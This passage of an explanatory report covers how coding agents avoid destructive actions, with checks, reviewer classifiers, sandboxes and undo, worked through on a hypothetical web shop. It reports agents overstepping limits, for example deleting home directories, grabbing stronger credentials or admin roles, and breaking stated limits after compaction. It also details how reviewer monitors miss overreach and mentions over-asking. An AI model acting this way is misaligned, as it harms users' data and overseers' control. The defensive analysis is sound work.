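Agents that read before they edit tend to do better. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analyzed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks. Agents that made their first edit later tended to solve more tasks, with a correlation of 0.68 (1 would be perfect). One agent using Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately and solved 15% of tasks, while one using Claude Opus 4.5 waited about nine steps and solved nearly 80%.

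This doesn't show that waiting would have helped the weaker agent, since the newer model was also far better at writing code. The agents' habits barely varied with the size of the fix, so they weren't reading more when a task required it. More reading wouldn't have prevented every failure. On 12 tasks that no agent solved, even though they needed only a short fix, the best agents always found the right file but usually fixed a symptom instead of the cause.

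Opening many files can also be a sign of trouble. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that for every model there was usually a point beyond which opening more files signaled struggle rather than success. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) gave agents material from earlier, related tasks, which helped only when it was short and well chosen. When agents retrieved the material freely, the gains were often small, and irrelevant material could make results worse.

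### A procedure for risky actions

An agent about to do something that is hard to undo, or that affects other people, therefore needs a few specific facts more than it needs a tour of the repository. The following steps cover the accidents described earlier:

1. Resolve the exact target: the full path, branch or resource ID, after following links, variables and mounts.
2. Find who or what refers to it.
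3. Establish who last changed it, and when.
4. Check whether another usable copy exists.
5. List what the action will trigger.
6. Repeat any check whose answer could have changed, immediately before acting.
7. If an answer is missing or surprising, stop. Leave the target alone, and ask or report.

The first step would have caught the wrong `$HOME` and the nested junctions, the fourth applies to PocketOS, and the sixth to the state file at DataTalks.Club. These matches are made in hindsight, and nobody seems to have tested the list in an experiment. Running through the whole list would be excessive before editing a committed file that only the agent is working on, but it is worth the minute or two it takes before deleting an ignored directory.

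### Deleting the directory

In the web shop, suppose the nightly export runs from the server's scheduler, cron, and not from a script in the repository. The agent wants to delete `dump_old/` and works through the list:

| Step | Command | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Target | `realpath dump_old` | An ordinary directory inside the repository, not a link to somewhere else |
| | `findmnt -T dump_old` | It is on the server's own disk |
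| | `find dump_old -ls` | Fourteen database dumps and no links; the newest dates from 2:30 last night |
| 2. References | `git grep -n dump_old` | Only the line in `.gitignore` |
| | `grep -r dump_old /etc/cron*` | A nightly job that writes a dump there, and a weekly job that uploads one to a cloud account |
| 3. Last change | `git log -- dump_old` | Nothing, because Git ignores the directory |
| | `git blame .gitignore` | Who added the ignore rule, and when |
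| 4. Other copies | `find / -name "*.sql.gz" -mtime -7` | No other recent dump in the places it could search, and several "Permission denied" messages |

The agent stops at step 4. It has learned that a copy is supposed to exist in the cloud, but it doesn't have the password it needs to check. The date alone would have justified stopping earlier. It leaves the directory in place and tells the user what it found, including the name in `.gitignore` of someone who may know more. Step 5 would also have shown that tonight's export might fail if its directory were gone.

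An agent that stopped after `git grep` would have concluded that nothing uses the directory, because that command searches only the files Git tracks. The search of the cron files succeeds only because the cron entry names the directory. If the entry had called a program that contained the path, this search would have found nothing either. A list of running processes would show the job only if the agent checked while it was running, at 2:30 a.m.

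An empty result therefore means the agent found no match in the places it searched. The "Permission denied" messages show which places this search could not read. Agents often discard such messages by adding `2>/dev/null` to a command, as Haiku did in 16 of the 38 runs in which it used the outdated test folder. When an agent is looking for backups, that would make an incomplete search look complete.

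### Pushing the fix

The agent has also fixed the invoice bug and wants to push it:

| Step | Command | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Target | `git branch --show-current` | The agent is on `main` |
| | `git log --oneline origin/main..main` | Which commits a push would send |
| 2 and 3. Other people's work | `git diff billing.py` | The fix, along with changes the agent didn't make |
| 4. Other copies | `git stash list` and `git branch -a` | No stash or branch that might hold the colleague's edits |
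| 5. Triggers | `git grep -n -A3 "^on:" -- .github/workflows` | A push to `main` starts a deployment |
| | `gh api repos/{owner}/{repo}/environments/production` | Nobody has to approve it |

The last command works only if the agent has a GitHub login. Based on the results, the agent stages only its own lines, commits them on a separate branch and opens a pull request, rather than using `git commit -a` or pushing to `main`.

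In step 6, just before committing, the agent runs `git diff --cached` to see exactly what the commit will contain. Staging has already copied the agent's lines, so if the colleague saves `billing.py` then, the colleague's new text stays out of the commit.

Fresh information matters even for small edits. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) applied 640 edits to Python files that had changed slightly since the edits were prepared. Edits that specified line numbers silently damaged 99.1% of files that had shifted by a single line. Edits that quoted the text to replace and required an exact, unambiguous match never changed the wrong place. If the quoted text was missing, they failed with an error, as Codex's patches do.

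Althoubi also built an automatic check that tests whether a shell command has valid syntax, a program that exists and real options. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. It would pass `rm -rf dump_old`, which is a valid command with the wrong target. The agent can discover that mistake only by checking the target.

After all this, the agent still doesn't know about the agreement to release nothing before Friday. If a reviewer merges the pull request on Wednesday, the shop deploys that day. The agent stopped at step 4 because it had a question about the cloud copy that it couldn't answer, but it has no particular reason to ask about a release date, because none of the commands lead it to that question.

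### Does checking prevent damage?

Few studies measure avoided damage. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) comes closest by recreating known incidents and counting how often agents repeat the harm. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 each faced ten destructive incidents, with no one to approve their commands. In nine of the ten, neither agent caused harm in any of its 27 sessions. These included running `terraform destroy` with an old state file, as happened at DataTalks.Club, and the Replit deletion, where both models asked for permission during the code freeze.

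That is encouraging for agents that ran unattended, though 27 sessions is a small sample. An agent that caused harm in 10% of sessions would still get through 27 without an accident about 6% of the time. The harm counts also don't show why the agents did well. The agents may have checked more carefully, or learned about these well-known accidents in training.

The tenth incident involved deleting files after a check seemed to confirm that deleting them was safe. Both agents caused the same harm in every session, although neither lost any files in a matched control version. Neither model detected a hazard that passed the user's own check, such as a placeholder with the right checksum (a hash used to confirm that two files are identical).

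The copy in step 4 must therefore be *usable*. Even if the agent got access to the cloud account and found a file of plausible size dated last week, the file might be an incomplete export. Restoring it into an empty test database would be much better evidence, but that takes longer, and many agents won't have permission to do it.

### Facts that get lost in a long session

An agent can find the right fact and later fail to use it. Khatri cites earlier research showing that models use long texts unevenly and often neglect material in the middle. An agent that reads the cron entry for `dump_old/` and then 50 source files may overlook that entry when it returns to the cleanup.

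The number of dependent steps may be a bigger problem than the length of the context, though. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on business decisions rather than code and found that success declined as the number of dependent steps grew, but not as the amount of text did. Shortening the text made the decline steeper. If this carries over to coding, an agent can't solve the problem just by keeping less in its context.

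Compaction loses some kinds of information more than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that coding benchmark scores barely changed when models that can hold a million tokens were forced to compact at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000. In records of real sessions, however, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The usual benchmarks would hardly detect this loss, because an agent can build the right feature after forgetting that it shouldn't touch the database folder.

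*The Missing Boundary* (2026) gave agents a legitimate task and an opportunity to break a stated limit. After compaction, the agents never broke the limit when the summary included it, but they broke it 87% of the time when the summary left it out.

The harness writes the summary before anyone knows which facts will matter, so it is hard to guarantee that the right ones survive. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) adds that each later summary builds on the previous one and can only lose more information. Of the agents examined in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), only Gemini CLI checks its own summary.

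Facts about the workspace are easier to recover than instructions, because the agent can look them up again. If compaction drops the date of the newest dump, the agent can find it with `find dump_old -ls`. But a warning the user typed earlier may exist only in the conversation. An agent can avoid losing such warnings by writing them to a file as soon as it receives them and rereading that file before any risky action.

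## Protections for what an agent cannot find out

After its survey, the agent in the web shop still doesn't know whether the cloud account holds a usable copy of the database, or that the team agreed to release nothing before Friday. A person may be able to tell it. If nobody does, the shop depends on measures that work even when the agent is wrong, by limiting what its commands can reach or by making their effects reversible.

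### When a question is worth asking

The earlier calculation for `dump_old/` assumed that the owner knew the answer. If the agent has inspected the directory and found nothing suspicious, there is still a chance of about 1 in 490 that it holds the only copy, so deleting it loses about 20 minutes on average. A 15-minute question is therefore worthwhile only if the person asked knows the answer at least 74% of the time.

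A person may also confidently give a wrong answer. If the agent asks "May I delete `dump_old/`?", the user sees the same misleading name as the agent and probably agrees. A better question is "`dump_old/` contains a database dump from 2:30 last night. Do you know of another current copy?" A user who has never heard of the nightly export now has a reason to find out. The agent can leave the directory in place and finish the rest of the task while it waits for an answer.

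*SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which agents clarify a client's incomplete requirements, gives its agent similar instructions. The agent has to inspect the material first, then ask focused questions based on what it found, preferably about one decision at a time. It should treat existing code's behavior as evidence of what the client wants, but not as proof.

Much of the research on clarifying questions concerns gaps in the request itself. *ClarEval* (2026) makes clear programming tasks ambiguous by leaving out information, removing a constraint or substituting a vague term, then tests whether the agent asks for clarification. *Asking What Matters* (2026) works on generating better questions about underspecified software tasks, which could reduce the burden on users. But the agent in the web shop has no doubts about the release date, so better questions won't help there. The team can instead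 require the agent to ask before certain types of action, such as any that could reach customers.

Asking for confirmation works best when the risk is obvious from the action itself. In OpenAI's tests of whether models ask for confirmation while operating a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.99 for high-stakes communications, where 1 is best. An agent can easily recognize a payment, but deleting a directory of old exports looks like routine cleanup, and the agent may not know of a fact that would make it dangerous.

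An agent can also ask too many questions. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made an assumption, and it may stop when the user expects it to continue. OpenAI suggests prompts to counter this, including an instruction to do all the authorized work first and leave the user's approval of a concrete result as the final step. In the web shop, the user would then approve a finished pull request.

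Some of the other wording is riskier for an agent with limited context. It tells the model to proceed unless an action is "clearly destructive or irreversible", and deleting `dump_old/` isn't clearly either. It also tells the model not to add warnings or approval steps "due to hypothetical risk", which includes the risk of breaking a dependency nobody has found yet. A team that copies these prompts could add a rule that deleting anything Git cannot restore always requires permission.

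### Why people approve almost everything

Many harnesses ask the user to approve individual commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read plans more critically than individual commands.

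Anthropic also tested this. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval. Even so, a team shouldn't rely on a developer to catch a mistake after 50 prompts.

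Even an attentive user may learn little from a permission prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever the script does, and a prompt for `rm -rf dump_old` contains no information about last night's export.

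### Reviewers that are also models

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user. Auto mode has been the default on several plans since August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that version 2.1.283 made it the default on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that checks some of Claude's actions before they run. File reads, searches and edits inside the project run without review. Shell commands and most other actions go to a classifier, which makes a quick decision and then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged. If it blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to take over. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed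 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool output. Anthropic withholds the output so that malicious text in a file can't influence the classifier's decision. The classifier therefore has even less information about the workspace than the agent does. When the agent lists `dump_old/`, the classifier receives the command but not the dates in the listing.

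The classifier can still protect the backup because its rules concern permission. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", and the classifier should block a batch deletion of remote branches because the request didn't clearly cover them. By the same reasoning, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize deleting `dump_old/`. The default rules also block direct pushes to `main` and production deployments, which would protect the agreement about Friday even though the classifier has no information about it.

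Judging permission is also where the classifier is weakest. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorized actions (81%). Some of these never reached the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70% among the types of action it does review. Anthropic's 17% comes from its employees' real sessions, but a request like "Clean up the repo" has more in common with the ambiguous requests in the stress test.

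Giving the classifier more information seems to help. In Apollo Research's tests of auto mode with synthetic attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by adding context about the environment. Apollo Research is an AI safety company. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, the classifier now receives the current Git status, which would show that `billing.py` has uncommitted changes but would omit `dump_old/` because Git ignores it.

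Auto mode also did far better than the paid testers, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands they were shown. The danger was visible in the commands themselves, so this result is weak evidence about commands whose danger depends on the workspace. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

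OpenAI's Codex places its reviewer at the edge of the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| The reviewer approved them | 713 |
| The reviewer rejected them, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
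| The reviewer rejected them, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The reviewer rejected 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives relevant tool output and can run read-only checks, so it could discover a fact that the agent had overlooked. But it rarely runs such checks. In the web shop, the reviewer would normally not be involved, because `dump_old/` is inside the workspace, where the sandbox lets the agent delete files.

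### Trying a command first

A dry run, such as `git clean -n` or `terraform plan`, shows what a command would do without doing it. It can't show who relies on the files or resources it lists. `git push --dry-run` shows which branches a push would update, but not any deployment the push would trigger.

The result of a dry run can also go out of date. Terraform protects against this if the user saves the plan to a file and applies that file, because it will not apply a saved plan once the state has changed. At DataTalks.Club, a deletion plan saved before the old state file arrived would have failed instead of deleting the course platform.

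Most commands have no dry run. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which should delete build files and then rebuild the program. The project's Makefile determines what the command deletes, which is only the build directory in one workspace but the source code and Git history in another.

Their system, Caper, runs each command for real, but in a container that it can restore:

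1. It takes a snapshot of the container and runs the command with the network disabled.
2. It holds back the output and prepares a short report of changed files, attempts to connect to the network, and access to passwords.
3. A separate model compares the report with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

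They tested it on 102 tasks in which the agent had to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command, in which the tool did only what it was supposed to do.

| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's reviewer, given only the conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
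| The same reviewer, with effects predicted from the code | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same reviewer, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without observed effects, Caper's reviewer prevented much of the harm only by also blocking most of the harmless twins. The twins pose the same problem as the two web shops with identical directory listings. Wu and colleagues ran each task only once with each system, but the difference between 61.8% and 1.0% is far too large to be due to chance.

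If the agent tried to delete `dump_old/`, Caper would report that the command removed fourteen database dumps. It could not report whether the cloud account held another copy, but the number and type of files might be enough for the reviewer to block the command. In one of the paper's examples, the reviewer blocked a database migration because the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 KB and there was no backup.

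Caper can restore only the container's files. It cannot undo the effects of a request that a trial run sends to a real server, so it disables the network. A push to GitHub therefore needs some other protection.

### Sandboxes, worktrees and credentials

A sandbox can prevent damage even if no one recognizes the danger. Willison reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 most often deleted home directories when it ran in full-access mode without the sandbox. A sandbox that allowed writing only in the workspace would have blocked those deletions, regardless of the model's assumptions about `$HOME`.

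A sandbox does not protect files inside its boundary. Of Zhong and colleagues' reports of incidents and demonstrated attacks, 42% involved harm outside the project, so most of the harm was inside it, where an agent normally needs to write. Sandboxes also interfere with legitimate work such as test suites and builds, which leads some users to turn them off. Some harnesses offer to rerun a blocked command without the sandbox, and the user then has to judge the command from its text.

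A sandbox does not protect a remote service that it lets the agent contact. It handles a request to delete a disk at a hosting company like any other network traffic. If the agent needs that service for its task, only the service or the agent's credentials can limit what the agent does there.

If the agent works in a new worktree of the web shop, `git clean -xfd` can't remove `dump_old/` and `git reset --hard` can't discard the colleague's changes, because neither is in that worktree. But the agent can still reach the original directory by its path, and all worktrees share one stash, so `git stash pop` in one may restore changes that somebody stashed in another. Running the agent in a sandbox limited to its worktree keeps it away from the original working files, but the sandbox must also let it write to the shared Git directory so that it can commit.

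Credentials can limit what the agent does on other machines. The web shop could give it a GitHub account that can push to separate branches but not to `main`, and a database login that can only read. On the server, the agent could run as its own operating-system user, without write access to the dumps. These limits protect the backup and the release date even if the agent doesn't know about them, but somebody has to set the limits up beforehand.

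They also fail if the agent finds a more powerful credential, as it did at PocketOS. Auto mode is supposed to block an agent that responds to a login error by searching for other tokens. It also caught a case at Anthropic in which someone asked Claude to set up new read-only access to billing data and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

### Reversing an action

Recovery often fails. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell what happened to the data, it was easy to recover in 31%, took substantial effort to recover in 29%, and was partly or completely lost in 40%. People are more likely to write about serious losses, so these shares don't apply to agents' mistakes in general.

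Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly:

- Somebody has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is undoing the action can restore that state without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

For tracked files, the agent can meet the first condition by running `git branch before-agent $(git stash create)` before it starts work. This records the current contents of every tracked file, including the colleague's saved changes to `billing.py`, without changing the working files. It doesn't include untracked or ignored files.

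Checkpoints in a harness tend to have similar gaps. Claude Code's checkpoints cover only edits made with its own file tools. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, whose undo log has the same limit, so OpenDev also takes hidden Git snapshots at each step that modifies files. It creates them with `git add .`, which normally skips ignored files, so they would still not protect `dump_old/`.

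A snapshot of the file system does include ignored files. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps the agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after each command, shows the agent which files changed, and lets it return to an earlier state. They tested it with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of them. In the other 3, the changes seemed to fit the task, so the agent kept them, but the user could still reject them.

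Wu and colleagues got a less favorable result when they tested YoloFS on their own 102 tasks with another model. The agent reversed changes in 66 runs, and 35% of the tasks still ended in harm. That figure apparently leaves out the user's final review, but the result still shows that an agent can't reliably judge the effects of a command it has just run.

Restoring an old state can destroy somebody's work. Waghmare and Sufi had a writer change a file after an agent had edited it, then tried different ways to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file from a snapshot erased the later change. A three-way merge, which compares both versions with the original, kept the later change if it was in a separate paragraph and stopped if the edits overlapped. In a similar test, removing a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but also erased a row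 that somebody had since added to the table.

GoEX, an early research system from 2024, let a model's actions run and relied on undo and damage limits, with a person checking the results afterward. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, automated the decision to undo for agents that repair faults in cloud services. Before each repair attempt of up to 20 commands, their system records the current state. Afterward, it calculates how serious the fault is:

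severity = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × failed machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers. If the severity has risen, or the whole system has crashed, STRATUS undoes the commands, starting with the last. Using GPT-4o, a much older model than today's, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in one benchmark. It solved 2 with only one attempt, and 3 when it could retry but not undo the failed attempt. Undo made the agent more successful as well as safer, because each new attempt started from a clean state.

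Deleting the web shop's only backup would trigger no alert, so the severity would stay the same and STRATUS would keep the change. But STRATUS also replaces some destructive commands with reversible ones. It moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them, which would save the shop's backup even if no one knew what the file was. However, STRATUS is designed on the assumption that only one agent makes changes at a time, which would be false while the colleague is editing `billing.py`.

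The agent in the web shop could likewise move `dump_old/` to a holding area that somebody empties a month later. The nightly export might fail because its directory is gone. Anyone who reads the error message learns about the dependency while the files still exist, but if nobody reads it, the shop stops getting new dumps. The delay also has to be longer than the time between uses, so a month is enough for a nightly job but not for files that an accountant needs once a year.

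The strongest protection for the database is a backup on another system, where the agent's credentials can't delete or overwrite it. PocketOS kept its backups on the same system as its database, and the agent's credentials could delete them. A separate backup protects the database no matter which facts in the example the agent doesn't know, as long as somebody regularly tests that the database can be restored from it.

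### Effects that nobody can reverse

Some actions can't meet Waghmare and Sufi's third condition. Correcting a wrong invoice doesn't change the fact that the customer has seen it. A developer can withdraw a faulty package from a public registry, but people who have already installed it still have their copies. Replacing a leaked password prevents further use of it but doesn't recover anything somebody has already copied.

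*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions by whether a later action can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorization for the last group. People may disagree about where an action belongs. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools that agents can use. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI, only half of the new ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were more cautious.

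Undo can lead an agent to repeat an irreversible action. If the agent emails a customer and the harness then restores an earlier checkpoint of the session, the restored agent has no record of the email and may send it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes ACRFence, which addresses this by keeping a log of irreversible effects outside the checkpoint. It also describes Planarian, which restores local files from a snapshot and runs compensating actions for remote changes. The remote changes are compensated for only if such actions exist and succeed.

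Few systems handle these cases. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered a way to roll back changes. Until that improves, the safest approach is for the agent to prepare messages, publications and releases, and for a person to send them.

### The measures applied to the web shop

Each column in this table is one of the five gaps in the agent's knowledge, with an example from the web shop.

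| Measure | Not read: a push to `main` deploys | Out of reach: whether the cloud copy exists | Changed since: `billing.py` | Known only to people: no release before Friday | Read and lost: the date of the newest dump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a person | Helps if they know the pipeline | Helps if they can check the account | No; the colleague may save again after answering | Helps if a rule triggers the question | Helps if they know about the export |
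| Automatic reviewer | Helps if it blocks pushes to `main` | Helps if it blocks unrequested deletions | Not for edits that skip review | Helps if it blocks pushes to `main` | Helps if it blocks unrequested deletions |
| Dry run | No; it shows the push but not the deployment | No | Only immediately before the write | No | Shows the directory, but not the date |
| Sandbox | Helps if it blocks the push | Not if the dump is inside it | Not if the file is inside it | Helps if it blocks the push | Not if the dump is inside it |
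| Worktree | No | Keeps the dump out of the agent's directory | Keeps the two copies apart until the merge | No | Keeps the dump out of the agent's directory |
| Limited credentials | Help if they exclude `main` | Help if the agent can't write to the dumps | No; the agent needs to edit the file | Help if they exclude `main` | Help if the agent can't write to the dumps |
| Undo | Restores the old version, but doesn't recall emails | Needs a copy that includes ignored files | Needs a copy of the colleague's latest save | Restores the old version, but doesn't recall emails | Needs a copy that includes ignored files |
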